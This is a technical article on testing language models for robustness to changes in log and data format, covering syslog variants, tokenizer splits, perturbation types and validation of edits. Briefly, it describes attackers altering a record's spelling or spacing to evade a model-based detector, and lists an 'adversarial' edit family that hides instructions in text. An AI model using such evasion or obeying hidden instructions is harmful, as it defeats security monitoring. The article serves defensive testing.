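# Testing language models against changes in input format: character, token and structural perturbations

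## What input format drift is and how it reaches a language model

Input format drift is a change over time in the written form of incoming data, while the facts in the data stay the same. It reaches language models through input that other software produces, such as system logs, exported tables or tool output. When a vendor ships an update, an administrator connects a new source or a company replaces its logging tool, the same kind of event can start to arrive with its date in another style or its fields in another order. Engineers can test for the effect beforehand by making controlled edits of this kind, called perturbations, and checking whether the model's output changes.

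### One failed login in three formats

Many computers and network devices report events through syslog, a protocol for sending short messages to a central collector. Lonvick (2001), in *The BSD syslog Protocol*, described the format then in use, which goes by the number RFC 3164. One of the examples is a user (with the author's own name) who tried and failed to become root, the administrator account. With `web01` as the machine's name in place of the original one, the record reads:

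```
<34>Oct 11 22:14:15 web01 su: 'su root' failed for lonvick on /dev/pts/8
```

Gerhards (2009), in *The Syslog Protocol*, set out the successor, RFC 5424, and reworked the same example. With the same change of machine name, and without an invisible mark that declares the text encoding, it reads:

```
<34>1 2003-10-11T22:14:15.003Z web01.example.com su - ID47 - 'su root' failed for lonvick on /dev/pts/8
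```

Other logging tools store events as JSON, a notation that pairs every value with a name. The choice of names and their order rests with whoever configures the tool, so this is one possible version among many:

```
{"outcome":"failed","command":"su root","user":"lonvick","tty":"/dev/pts/8","program":"su","host":"web01.example.com","facility":4,"severity":2,"time":"2003-10-11T22:14:15.003Z"}
```

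An analyst would conclude from all three that lonvick tried `su root` on web01 on the evening of 11 October and failed, even though almost everything else in them differs.

| | RFC 3164 | RFC 5424 | JSON version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | local time, no year | year, milliseconds and time zone | as in RFC 5424, but last in the record |
| Priority | `34` in angle brackets | the same, then a version number | two separate fields, 4 and 2 |
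| Machine | short name | full domain name | full domain name |
| Missing process number | nothing | a hyphen | no field |
| What marks a field | position and punctuation | position, with spaces between | its name |

The priority is one fact that can take two forms. Syslog multiplies a code for the type of source (4, security messages) by eight and adds a code for urgency (2, critical), which gives 34. The newer format also includes more information than the older one. A question about whether the attempt succeeded has the same answer in all three records, but the first record doesn't include the year.

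Conventional parsers follow fixed rules, so very small differences in format can cause errors. Lonvick describes a device that adds a time zone and a year after the time, which causes a parser to read `CST` as the machine's name. In RFC 5424, a record may include blocks of named values in square brackets, with no space allowed between them. Gerhards shows that a single space between two blocks turns the second into part of the free-text message. A language model has no such fixed grammar, so it may ignore the stray space, or it may return a wrong answer without an error message.

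### How a tokenizer splits the record

All of these differences pass through the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, the units a language model reads. A token is often a word or part of a word. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) explain the usual method, byte-pair encoding, in *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer*. Byte-pair encoding starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a training text, replaces that pair everywhere with a new symbol, and repeats. Three rounds of merging shorten the toy string `aaabdaaabac` from eleven symbols to five. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token has a number, which selects a row of learned values that goes into the model in place of the text.

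Before any merging, GPT-2's tokenizer cuts the text into pieces. It puts letters, digits and other symbols into separate pieces, attaches a single space to the piece after it, and puts any further spaces into a piece of their own. Merges never cross from one piece to the next, so a reader can work out the piece boundaries by hand. The table shows them for three words of the failed login, with ␣ standing for a space. Its last column follows the rules for two newer OpenAI tokenizers, cl100k and o200k, as given in Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.1.5*.

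| Fragment | GPT-2 | cl100k and o200k |
|---|---|---|
| `failed␣for␣lonvick` | `failed` `␣for` `␣lonvick` | the same |
| `failed␣␣for␣lonvick` | `failed` `␣` `␣for` `␣lonvick` | the same |
| `failed,for,lonvick` | `failed` `,` `for` `,` `lonvick` | `failed` `,for` `,lonvick` |

A piece may still split into several tokens, as an unusual name like `lonvick` probably does. But the extra space adds a token to the sequence, and the comma leaves `for` without its leading space. In GPT-2's vocabulary, `␣for` and `for` are separate entries, each with its own row of values.

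Timestamps differ even more, with GPT-2's rule splitting `Oct 11 22:14:15` into seven pieces and `2003-10-11T22:14:15.003Z` into fourteen. The newer rules, which allow at most three digits in a piece, also split the year into `200` and `3`. Removing the header can also move the boundaries, because GPT-2's rule checks for English contractions such as `'s` first. If the message stands alone and begins with `'su root'`, the first two pieces are `'s` and `u`. With a space in front, they are `␣'` and `su`.

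Some edits never reach the model because the tokenizer removes them. Hugging Face's *Normalization and pre-tokenization* shows how three tokenizers handle a sentence with a doubled space. GPT-2's keeps the extra space as a separate piece, while those of Google's BERT (2018) and T5 (2019) drop it, so doubling a space can test GPT-2 but not the other two. The BERT tokenizer in that example also lowercases the text.

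Changing the token sequence does not necessarily change the model's answer. If both date styles appeared many times in the training data, the model may well treat them alike, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

### Templates, values and the model's task

Most log lines come from a statement in a program's source code that joins fixed wording, called the log template, to values known only at run time. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on language models for log analysis, gives the example "Jetty bound to port 62267" from the data-processing software Hadoop. The next run may have port 62258, so the template is `Jetty bound to port <*>`, with a placeholder for the number. In the failed login, `lonvick` and `/dev/pts/8` are clearly values. `root` is harder to classify, because it is a value only if the program could have written another account name there.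 The review lists such unclear boundaries among the persistent difficulties of log parsing, the task of separating templates from values.

Drift in a log typically changes the template or the header before it, but not the facts in the values. Headers come from a logging library and its configuration, and they change slowly. Developers write the message bodies by hand and change them as the code evolves. Ma and colleagues list upgraded dependencies, new configuration and rewording for clarity among the causes of drift. Older parsers then tend to fail by splitting one event into several templates or merging different events into one.

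How much format drift reaches a language model depends on how the logs are processed first. According to *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025), tokenization typically applies only to the free-text content of a log line. In a system built that way, a new timestamp style affects the header parser rather than the model. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes a monitoring tool that security teams often use to collect logs from many sources and convert them to a common form. This shields the model from changes the tool can handle, though an update to the tool itself could alter the format of every source at once. Models used as agents have less protection. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which a model queries log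 stores and other tools, reads the results and decides what to look up next. If a tool's output format changes during an investigation, the model has to handle the change while the investigation is under way.

A model may classify a record or a sequence of records, for instance as normal or anomalous. It may extract fields, such as the user and the terminal in the failed login. Or it may score how unusual a record is, for example by its surprisal, the negative log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Models like BERT usually serve as encoders that turn the record into a list of numbers, which a smaller classifier then uses. Models like GPT generate an answer as text. The same drift can cause errors at different points in these designs, which is one reason to test the whole system and not just the model.

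### The basic comparison

Let *x* be a record, *y* the correct answer to a question about it, *f* the model together with its prompt and settings, and *t* an edit. If *y* is still the correct answer after the edit, *t* is a label-preserving edit. The test compares

*f*(*x*) with *f*(*t*(*x*)), where *y* is the correct answer for both.

Let *x* be the older syslog record and *t* its conversion to JSON. The answer *y* to the question "Did the attempt succeed?" is "no". If a model answers "no" when given the syslog version and "yes" when given the JSON version, its answer has changed even though the facts are the same. A tester should repeat both runs before blaming the format, because many models choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same input.

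Whether an edit is label-preserving depends on the task. Converting the RFC 5424 record back to RFC 3164 removes the year, because the older format's timestamp has no field for it. The answer to "Did the attempt succeed?" stays the same, but "In which year?" can no longer be answered from the record.

A model that answered "no" to everything would give matching outputs on every pair, so the comparison also needs *y*. A test should also include edits that change the label, such as replacing `failed` with `succeeded`, to check that the model changes its output when it should.

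Ma and colleagues describe LogBench, a benchmark with the same structure that edits program code instead of log records. It contains pieces of code in their original form and in a rewritten version that looks different but does the same thing. Models have to restore the missing log statements. If a model does equally well on the rewritten code, it is probably relying more on what the code does than on how it looks. The study tested models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

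### Changes that resemble drift

The comparison changes only the form of the input and keeps the facts, the correct answer and the model the same. In a working system, any of these can change, sometimes several in the same week.

The events that a log records may also change. If an update makes a server retry a failed connection three times, new lines appear in the log because the server is behaving differently, and *y* may change along with *x*. The term "unstable logs" means logs whose messages or event sequences change as the software or its environment changes, so it covers both this case and drift. A fall in accuracy on unstable logs therefore does not by itself show that changes in wording caused the model's errors.

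The criteria for labelling a log record may change while the record stays the same. A security team that used to flag every failed `su root` might decide to flag only the third within an hour. The same record then has a new correct label, and a model that gives the old label is out of date, however well it reads the format. Published datasets have a similar problem because, as Ma and colleagues point out, they do not all define an anomaly in the same way.

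A provider can also replace the model behind a service, which changes *f*. To account for this, an engineer can log the exact model version with each result and rerun the unedited records after every update. Otherwise, a drop in performance caused by the new model could be mistaken for one caused by the new format.

Some attacks are easy to tell apart from drift because they change the facts reported. Lonvick, for example, describes an intruder who stops a critical process and then sends a forged message that it has restarted. Bilal and colleagues include compromised evidence of this sort in their threat model for agents. But an intruder might also leave the facts of a record intact and alter only its spelling or spacing to get it past a detector. Such an edit can look just like an ordinary one, but it is chosen differently. An attacker can try a thousand variants and keep the one that fools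 the model, whereas a vendor changes a date format without considering the model. A drift test samples the edits that ordinary maintenance produces, so passing it is weak evidence of safety against an attacker searching for the worst case.

### Why a score on one format does not carry over

Suppose a model correctly labels 98 out of 100 test records, all in the older syslog format. It may have used the fact that `failed` describes the outcome of the attempt. Or it may have relied on a pattern in the test set, such as a program name that appears only in the bad records, always in the same place. Both explanations are consistent with the score, and only records in another format can distinguish them.

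Log research has relied heavily on tests that cannot make this distinction. Ma and colleagues find that a large part of the literature depends on a few public datasets, above all HDFS, from Hadoop's file system, and BGL, from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer. They call for benchmarks that reflect drift, rare events and differences between systems, instead of fixed splits of the same logs. A few frequent templates make up most of a typical log, so a parser can have a high average score across lines and still fail on rare templates, which include many of the messages that matter most in a breakdown. If a software update rewords one such message and the model stops recognising it, the overall score will hardly change.

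Ma and colleagues judge that language models tolerate variation in wording better than methods tied to the exact forms of past logs. But the studies behind that judgement use different data, prompts and models, and they warn against pooling the numbers. Their review supports choosing a language model where formats change often, but it does not give an error rate for a particular model when its logs switch from RFC 3164 to JSON.

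## How logs and data feeds change, and which edits simulate each change

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Log-Based Anomaly Detection on Unstable Log Data*, followed the log templates of a Microsoft online service with millions of users, which they call Service X, through eight versions. The service received new code about once a week. The number of templates grew from 2,204 in version 1.0 to 2,763 in version 8.0, when changed templates amounted to 30.3% of the total.

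The sequences of messages changed even more. Zhang and colleagues grouped messages that belonged to the same task and compared a day in June 2018 with a day in July. More than 90% of the July sequences were new. A single added message, `Setting OCSSession as *`, accounted for 84.2% of the new ones, and new paths through the code for the rest. A detector that compares whole sequences would fail to match nearly all of the July sequences to earlier ones.

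Zhang and colleagues attribute this instability to developers changing logging statements and to noise from collecting and processing the logs. A network error or an overloaded collector can lose, repeat or reorder messages, and a parser can misread them. Drain, a widely used parser, misread 1,377 of 7,401 sampled messages from Service X (18.6%), so some apparent changes in wording come from the parser, not the software. The study also uses Hadoop logs, but these give no evidence of how often formats change, because they came from an unmodified copy of the software with only 29 templates and the researchers had to add the changes themselves.

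Wani, Ackerman and colleagues (2023), in *Data Drift Monitoring for Log Anomaly Detection Pipelines*, found a larger shift in five services of one deployment. The IBM researchers extracted templates from 300,000 log lines from 2020 and counted how often each template occurred in 300,000 lines from 2022. The 2022 counts had at most 1% overlap with the 2020 templates. The researchers assume that the applications changed gradually over the two years, but they had no logs from the intervening period to check this. The figure also doesn't measure how many messages had a new meaning, because a line matches a template only if its fixed words are the same. A reworded message therefore counts as unknown, just as an entirely new one does.

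Ma and colleagues list causes of drift that affect different amounts of text. An edited logging statement changes one template, an upgraded library can change messages that the application's developers never wrote, and a new configuration can alter the layout of every line.

### Software updates

The Service X study includes real messages from before and after an update. Developers clarified a message about opening a channel by adding `for bindingId *`. They put the keyword `MiniMerge:` in front of another message to show the stage of execution, and removed the field `IsADocumentSession` from a third because the feature behind it was obsolete. *FlexParser* (Rücker and Maier, 2022) cites an earlier study of why developers edit log text, which found that 39% of the edits fixed inconsistencies, 36% clarified the text and 18% corrected spelling errors.

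An update can also change the header. OpenSSH, a common program for remote logins, split its server into two programs in OpenSSH's *release 9.8*. Some messages now carry the name `sshd-session` instead of `sshd`. A failed login could change like this:

```
Oct 11 22:14:15 web01 sshd[4721]: Failed password for lonvick from 192.0.2.7 port 50122 ssh2
Oct 11 22:14:15 web01 sshd-session[4721]: Failed password for lonvick from 192.0.2.7 port 50122 ssh2
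```

When the program name in a log record changes, the user, address and outcome stay the same, but a rule that looks for `sshd[` no longer matches. Kimura (2025), in *security/logcheck*, had to update a log-checking program's patterns for this reason. A tester can simulate the change by replacing the program name in every affected record.

Updates also add and remove whole types of message. *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that developers repeatedly remove logging code over the history of software projects. A test can simulate such a removal by deleting every record of one type, rather than a random selection of records.

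### New data sources

A new source usually leaves the old records unchanged and adds records in a different style. Wani and colleagues had to extract templates separately for each of their five services, which had 42 to 99 templates each. Ma and colleagues note that even modules of the same system can differ in separators and writing style.

The public logs in Rücker and Maier's study show how large such differences can be. HealthApp, a mobile health application, separates its fields with vertical bars and writes its timestamps in the form `20171223-22:15:29:606`. In a similar style, the failed `su root` from the previous section might read:

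```
20031011-22:14:15:003|su|web01|'su root' failed for lonvick on /dev/pts/8
```

A new source may also include events that the old ones never did. To test the format alone, a tester can rewrite existing records in the new source's style. The severity is the share of sources converted.

New sources also bring new values. Ma and colleagues point out that a port or machine name is still a value even though it may look constant within one deployment. If every record in a test set comes from `web01`, a model or parser could treat that name as part of the fixed wording. Replacing `web01` with `db07` in every record would expose this, provided that no question asks for the machine's name.

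### Changed logging tools

Version 12 (bookworm) of Debian, a Linux distribution, changed the default settings of rsyslog, its traditional tool for writing system messages to text files. The new timestamps include a time zone and fractions of a second, messages from the task scheduler cron go to their own file, and rsyslog no longer writes a second copy of messages from background services (Biebl, 2022). Debian warned users that the new timestamps might affect programs that analyse logs.

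The same release stopped installing rsyslog by default. Debian's *Issues to be aware of for bookworm* names the systemd journal, which stores messages in a binary format, as the alternative. The two tools write different records. According to Launchpad's *rsyslog (8.2306.0-2)* (2023), new log-checking patterns had to allow for both the longer timestamps and a process number that appears after `rsyslogd` in the journal.

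Converting a timestamp can also change the whitespace. The older syslog format pads a one-digit day with an extra space, as in `Oct␣␣1`, while the newer style writes `10-01`. The older format also omits the year and time zone, so a tester has to get both from another source and apply them consistently.

A new tool may also handle records less reliably. *CPSLint* (Odyurt, Sayilir and colleagues, 2026) lists missing line endings among the common faults in industrial sensor data. A missing line ending joins two records into one.

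### From causes to edits

The table matches these changes to edits at the level of characters, tokens, whitespace, delimiters, fields and records. Many changes can have more than one cause, and the table lists each under a typical one. The last column assumes that the model is asked what happened. If it were asked for the number of messages, for example, the edits could not repeat or delete any of the records being counted.

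| Cause | Observed change | Edit | Parameter | What must stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software update | Developers correct a spelling | Character: change the spelling in every record from the template | Templates affected | Names, numbers and codes |
| Software update | Developers add, drop or replace words | Token: make the same change throughout a template | Templates affected; words per template | Words that give the outcome, such as `failed` or `not` |
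| Software update | A program has a new name | Token: replace the name in every header | Programs affected | Machine, process number and message |
| Software update | A message loses an obsolete field | Field: delete the name and its value | Fields affected | Fields needed for the answer |
| Software update | A message type appears or disappears | Record: insert or delete all records of that type | Message types affected | Records needed for the answer |
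| New data source | Fields have another separator | Delimiter: replace the separator between fields | Separator; share of sources | The same character inside a value |
| New data source | Fields have other names or another order | Field: rename or reorder them | List of old and new names; new order | The meaning of each value |
| New data source | Records from several sources alternate | Record: merge the streams by time | Number of sources | Timestamps; order within each source |
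| Changed logging tool | Timestamps have another style | Character: rewrite every timestamp | Style, precision and time zone | The moment in time |
| Changed logging tool | Padding differs | Whitespace: add or remove spaces between fields | Number of spaces | Spaces inside messages and values |
| Changed logging tool | A process number appears | Field: add it after the program name | Programs affected | The same number for the same process |
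| Changed logging tool | Line endings go missing | Record: join a record to the next | Share of records | The text of both records |
| Changed logging tool | Messages repeat, arrive late or get lost | Record: repeat, reorder or delete records | Share of records; time window | Timestamps; records needed for the answer |

### How earlier studies built their edits

For their Hadoop test, Zhang and colleagues added or removed a few words in the templates. In a separate test, they deleted, repeated or shuffled unimportant messages within a sequence. They applied the edits at rates from 5% to 20% and measured the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most anomalies and raises few false alarms.

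Their own detector, LogRobust, is a small neural network from 2019 that represents each template by the meanings of its words. With edited templates, its F1 score fell from 0.95 at the lowest rate to 0.89 at the highest. Logistic regression, a simple classifier that used only the count of each known template, scored 0.96 on unedited logs but 0.39 and 0.11 at those two rates. At the highest rate it still found 87% of the anomalies, but only 6% of its alarms were correct. On Service X, where the changes were real, LogRobust scored 0.81 when trained on the June logs and tested on the July logs. The four older methods scored between 0.39 and 0.52.

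Later studies used similar edits at rates up to 30%. *EvLog* (Huo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) removed only messages far from any anomaly, and *LLM meets ML* (2024) limited its sequence changes to templates unlikely to alter the label.

Rücker and Maier studied the extraction of values. In each of seven public log collections they chose one key, the word that marks the value to extract. They then replaced it with a synonym or with a word meant to represent a spelling error or a change of meaning. Four of the seven were:

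| Logs | Original key | Synonym | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthApp | `totalCalories` | `totalCal` | `totalCallory` |
| Spark | `task` | `duty` | `tusk` |
| Blue Gene/L | `generated` | `created` | `gennerated` |
| Android | `lock` | `fix` | `lokk` |

Each test set had 2,000 lines. The new key appeared from line 500, 1,000 or 1,500 onwards, so the change covered 75%, 50% or 25% of the messages. This resembles an update that arrives partway through a log and stays in effect. But only lines that contain the key can change, and the key occurs in 15.3% of the Spark lines and 0.8% (about 16) of the Mac operating system lines. If these lines cluster in one part of the file, the share of them that changes can be far from the nominal 75%.

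Some of the replacements are also doubtful. In the Android message, replacing `lock` with `fix` changes the meaning, because `lock` refers to a mechanism that reserves a resource. In the Mac logs, changing `took` to `take` did not alter the model's input, because preprocessing reduced both words to the same token.

FlexParser, a small recurrent network trained only on unchanged records, had an average F1 score of 0.98. Its preprocessing gave each word an arbitrary number, so a synonym was no closer to the original word than a misspelling. Rücker and Maier conclude that the network used the text around the key. Their result shows that a model can tolerate a renamed key without knowing what the new name means.

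Odyurt and colleagues built their edits to test CPSLint, a language for cleaning sensor data from industrial machines. They damaged up to 0.5% of a table of measurements, in blocks of ten rows. They emptied one numeric column throughout a block to simulate a missing field, and deleted the block to simulate missing rows. They also shuffled the rows in two ways. In the first, each row keeps its timestamp, so sorting restores the original order. In the second, the shuffled rows receive new, increasing timestamps, so the original order is lost and a question about which reading came first can't be answered reliably.

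They also describe an edit that simulates misplaced line endings by joining each row in a block to the next, but it is missing from their list of supported edits and from their benchmark. The benchmark measured how much time and memory the cleaning programs used, and involved no language model. The edits imitate short faults, but a tester could imitate drift by emptying the column from a chosen moment to the end of the file.

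### Estimating edits from two versions of a feed

An engineer who has old and new versions of a feed can compare them to find which changes occur and how often. The cleanest method is to run the same work on both versions of the software, so that most differences come from the software rather than the activity being logged. Huo and colleagues did this with 22 workloads on versions 2.4.0 and 3.0.3 of Spark, a system for processing large datasets. When this is impossible, the engineer can compare logs from two periods, but some new messages may then reflect new activity.

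The next step is to extract templates from the old feed and match the new lines against them. If unmatched lines produce a template that resembles an old one that has disappeared, the developers probably reworded the logging statement; otherwise the statement is probably new. Zhang and colleagues avoided the parser's mistakes by comparing the logging statements in the source code. An engineer without the code can check a sample of the old and new template pairs by hand.

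The headers need to be compared separately. Wani and colleagues masked timestamps and removed common prefixes before extracting templates, as log pipelines often do, so comparing those templates would miss a new timestamp style even if it affected every line.

Finally, the engineer counts both templates and messages. Let *T* be the set of templates in either version, *C* the changed ones, and *nᵢ* the number of messages from template *i*. Then

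share of templates changed = |*C*| / |*T*|

share of messages changed = Σ*nᵢ* over *C* / Σ*nᵢ* over *T*.

The two can differ widely, as Huo and colleagues found for Spark:

| | Unchanged | Reworded | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging statements | 76.12% | 1.49% | 12.69% | 9.70% |
| Log messages | 91.16% | 8.75% | 0.07% | 0.02% |

Developers had reworded few statements, but these produced many messages. Most of the added and removed statements hardly ever ran. If a tester rewords 1.49% of templates at random, about 1.49% of messages will change on average, roughly a sixth of the share that changed in Spark. A realistic test suite for this update would reword some of the most frequent templates and include separate tests for rare but important ones.

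These rates apply to one upgrade of one program. For Hadoop, Huo and colleagues put the share of new messages between versions 2.10.2 and 3.3.3 at 3%. *ReLog* (2026) followed logging statements through the histories of ten Apache projects and found that most of the statements that changed did so only once. This suggests that one edit per template is a reasonable default for simulating a single update.

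### Random typos and systematic changes

A program writes the same fixed text every time it reaches a given logging statement. If a developer misspells `connection` as `conection`, the error appears in every message from that statement until someone corrects it. A common way to test a language model is to add typos at random, for instance by swapping letters in 5% of words, but this imitates people typing, who make different mistakes each time.

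Wani and colleagues similarly distinguish drift, which is systematic and sustained, from an anomaly, which is usually sporadic. In the Debian case, a pattern written for the old timestamp fails on every line, and a contributor to Debian's *Bug#1023596* (2022) warned that users would have to make the same change to all their own log-checking rules.

Random typos can also change the facts in a log message. Software copies addresses and port numbers into messages exactly, and changing a digit produces a different address or port. Correcting a word in the message template doesn't change those values.

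Random typos and template updates also give a model different context. Suppose a model reads 100 records from the same template. If random typos affect five of them, the other 95 still show the usual wording, which may help the model interpret the damaged ones. After an update, all 100 have the new wording, so the context contains no familiar example, though it does show that the new wording is consistent.

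Whether records change independently or together also affects how reliable a test is. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on an edit. If 1,000 records contain independent typos, the measured failure rate will usually be close to 10%, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. If all 1,000 share one reworded template and the model treats them alike, it will fail on all of them or none, and the standard deviation is 30 points. A tester needs many different templates and changes, because more records with the same change add little information.

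Random edits suit text that people typed, such as support tickets, and some transmission faults. Even in these cases the errors may cluster, which is why Odyurt and colleagues damaged blocks of rows instead of isolated ones. A gradual software update also produces a mixture of old and new records, but the mixture depends on which machines have been updated. If the update has reached 30 of 100 machines, the tester should convert every affected record from those 30 and leave the other 70 machines' records unchanged.

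## Generating the perturbed records and checking that the right answer is unchanged

An edit meant to change only a record's format can also change the right answer, and a tester may then blame the model for an error in the data. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) edited ordinary English text and tested three models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. They checked 937 apparent failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real. A false alarm can occur because the edit changed the right answer, or because the program comparing the outputs for the original and edited text misjudged them. Checking the edits before running the model prevents the first kind of false alarm.

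### The procedure

The example is the message from the failed OpenSSH login in the previous section, with the question "Did the login succeed?"

1. Choose records from many templates, including rare ones, and write down a question and the right answer for each. Keep the records that the model gets wrong in their original form, because an edit may also turn a wrong answer into a right one.
2. Protect the spans that decide the answer. Here that is the word `Failed`. Protect names, addresses and numbers too. If the edit has to rewrite a value, as when it converts a timestamp, protect the moment in time and not the characters.
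3. Apply one edit and store its seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. If the edit simulates a software update, make the random choice once per template and apply it to every record from that template.
4. Validate the result. Discard any edit that fails, and keep a note of the reason.
5. Save the clean and edited records as a pair, together with everything needed to repeat the edit.
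6. Combine edits only after each has passed on its own, and validate the combination again.

A saved pair could look like this:

```
{"question": "Did the login succeed?",
 "answer": "no",
 "clean":  "Failed password for lonvick from 192.0.2.7 port 50122 ssh2",
 "edited": "Failed  password for lonvick from 192.0.2.7  port 50122 ssh2",
 "edit": "double_space", "share_of_gaps": 0.25, "seed": 17,
 "expected": "same answer",
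 "checks_passed": ["protected spans", "parser"]}
```

The file includes the edited text because a seed reproduces an edit only as long as the code stays the same. The `expected` field follows a practice in *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing language models that grade other models' answers. *MAWILE* specifies where each type of edit applies, how the two outputs should relate and what checks the edit needs.

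The result of the last step needs its own check because two edits that are harmless separately can corrupt a record when combined. Suppose a record contains `web01,,sshd`, where the empty middle field marks a missing value. Replacing the commas with spaces gives `web01  sshd`, and the double space still marks the gap. If a second edit then reduces repeated spaces to one, the gap disappears and `sshd` moves into the wrong column. If the edits are applied in the opposite order, there are no repeated spaces to reduce, so the gap survives.

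### IBM's perturber

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an open-source tool from IBM (October 2026) that carries out the third step. Each call takes a text, the name of one edit, its settings and a seed, and returns the edited text. The tool doesn't run the model under test or compute a score. Engineers can use it as a Python library, from the command line or as a web service. The library and the web service gave byte-identical output in 378 comparisons.

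Most of the edits are deterministic, so the same text, settings and seed always give the same result. The tool resets its random number generator before every call and uses seed 0 if the caller gives none. Tran confirmed that the edits are reproducible by repeating each deterministic one 20 times across five seeds. Edits that use a language model to rewrite the text are not guaranteed to be reproducible, which is another reason to save the output.

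To combine edits, the caller passes the output of one call to the next, and the order matters. Capitalising each word of `hello world` and then merging the words gives `HelloWorld`, while merging first gives `Helloworld`. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found that the same two edits could lower the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, by different amounts depending on which came first.

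The catalogue has 68 edits in 11 families. Tran designed them for prompts in general, so only some are useful for simulating drift in logs.

| Family | Example | Use for log records |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Return the text unchanged | Baseline |
| Word-level | Add typos, replace synonyms, split words | Reworded messages, if values are protected |
| Character | Change case, insert look-alike letters | Limited; account names may be case-sensitive |
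| Formatting | Double spaces, replace spaces with tabs | New layouts |
| Schema | Reorder properties in a JSON Schema | Descriptions of JSON data, not the records |
| Normalization | Change date style or quotation marks | New timestamp styles |
| Padding | Add spaces or line breaks at both ends | Changes made by a log collector |
| Context | Put an emotional phrase before the text | None |
| Paraphrasing | Have a model reword the text | Reworded templates, after checking |
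| Reasoning | Restate a question with negations | None; it changes the question |
| Adversarial | Hide instructions in the text | Security tests, not drift |

Tran also tested whether the edits preserve meaning. The judge, Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.3-70B, rated 313 pairs of original and edited texts three times each. Formatting, normalization and padding edits scored 1.00, meaning that the judge rated all of those pairs as equivalent, and word-level edits scored 0.74. Edits that deliberately change the content averaged only 0.15, which shows that the judge didn't give every edit a high score. Tran also measured how many characters had changed, because nearly identical texts are easy to rate as equivalent.

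The scores come from only six source texts, of which one or two were JSON, so the schema family's low score is weak evidence about whether its edits work. The judge also tended to treat a change of structure as a change of message. A JSON Schema is a set of rules that define which JSON documents are valid, so a better check would be to test whether the old and new schemas accept the same documents across a large sample. The result still wouldn't apply to renamed fields in a JSON log, because this family edits the rules rather than the data.

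A score of 1.00 doesn't make an edit safe for logs either. In one of Tran's examples, the `quote_style` edit replaces the straight quotation marks in a JSON text with curly ones. The judge labeled the result equivalent, but a parser would reject it because JSON requires straight quotation marks. Similarly, a program that reads a log line by line would treat a wrapped line as two records, though wrapping is harmless in an essay.

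### Validation by rules and parsers

The check that takes the least work is a rule that compares the protected spans before and after the edit. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) used such a rule to check that edited versions of 100 school mathematics problems still contained the numbers needed for the answer. For most types of edit, language models then judged the meaning of the edited text. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (78.9%) passed. Golsefid did not check whether the new text still implied the original when an edit changed only the layout, because every word and number stayed in place.

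This reasoning doesn't carry over to logs, where position can determine what a value means. If a firewall record lists the source address first and the destination second, swapping them keeps every value but reverses the direction of the connection. To detect this, a tester can use a parser round trip:

1. Parse the clean record into named fields.
2. Write the new format from those fields.
3. Parse the new text with a different program.
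4. Compare every field with the original.

In the notation of the first section, with *P* as the parser for the old format and *P*′ as the parser for the new one, the edit passes if

*P*′(*t*(*x*)) = *P*(*x*),

once the tester has matched the old field names to the new ones and put equivalent values, such as two styles of the same timestamp, into a common form.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, similarly generated every format from one shared representation of the content. They converted medical, social and financial records to plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV, keeping the facts, the relations between them and the instructions to the model the same. Each version also had to look like a normal file of its type, so a CSV file with the whole record in one cell would not qualify, even if its facts and instructions were unchanged.

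A round trip can still miss errors. If the programs that write and read the new format share a mistake, such as swapping day and month, the two errors cancel out, so the second parser should be independent. Parsers can also change values without warning. Many JSON parsers round 9007199254740993 to 9007199254740992, so comparing long identifiers as text is safer. A Parser may also have information that is missing from the model's input. If an edit removes the column names from a CSV file, a parser with the list of columns can recover every field, but a model that sees only the values may be unable to tell the source address from the destination.

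### Validation by people

Parsers usually treat the free-text part of a message as a single value, so they can't tell whether a reworded message still means the same thing. Human reviewers can check this template by template, because records from one template share the same wording. If 1,000 records come from 40 templates, reviewers need to check 40 rewordings, plus a few records with unusual values.

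Reviewers should see only the edited record and answer the test question from it. If their answer differs from the stored one, the edit is faulty or the record is ambiguous. This is more reliable than asking whether the original and edited records are similar, since two very similar records can have different answers.

If reviewers find no errors in *n* randomly chosen edits, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. That limit is about 1% for 300 edits and 10% for 30. Romanou and colleagues used a model judge, which rated 99.8% of the cases it checked as keeping the crucial information. They also tested their human reviewers by mixing deliberately bad paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, into a set that was otherwise very good. Without the bad paraphrases, reviewers who gave every item a high score would have appeared to agree almost perfectly.

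### Where a general model judge fails

A language model can check far more edits than people can, but if it is asked to judge similarity of meaning, it may miss a change to the one detail that decides the answer. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) had seven models compare Wikipedia texts with copies in which one sentence had changed, and score their similarity in meaning from 0 to 100. When the change negated a sentence in a text of 15 to 19 sentences, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) scored 99% of the pairs at 90 or more, and the older GPT-4o (2024) scored 16% of them that high. The high scores are defensible because the texts are similar, but a tester who used GPT-5.6 Sol and accepted every edit scoring at least 90 would let nearly all of these negations through.

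Automatic similarity measures have the same problem. *What Happened in This Pipeline?* (2025) presents a method that compares software build logs by averaging the similarity of corresponding words. It gives a similarity of 0.66 to two lines that begin, after the date, with `Build error` and `Build success`. The pair `error` and `success` scores 0, but the rest of the line raises the average.

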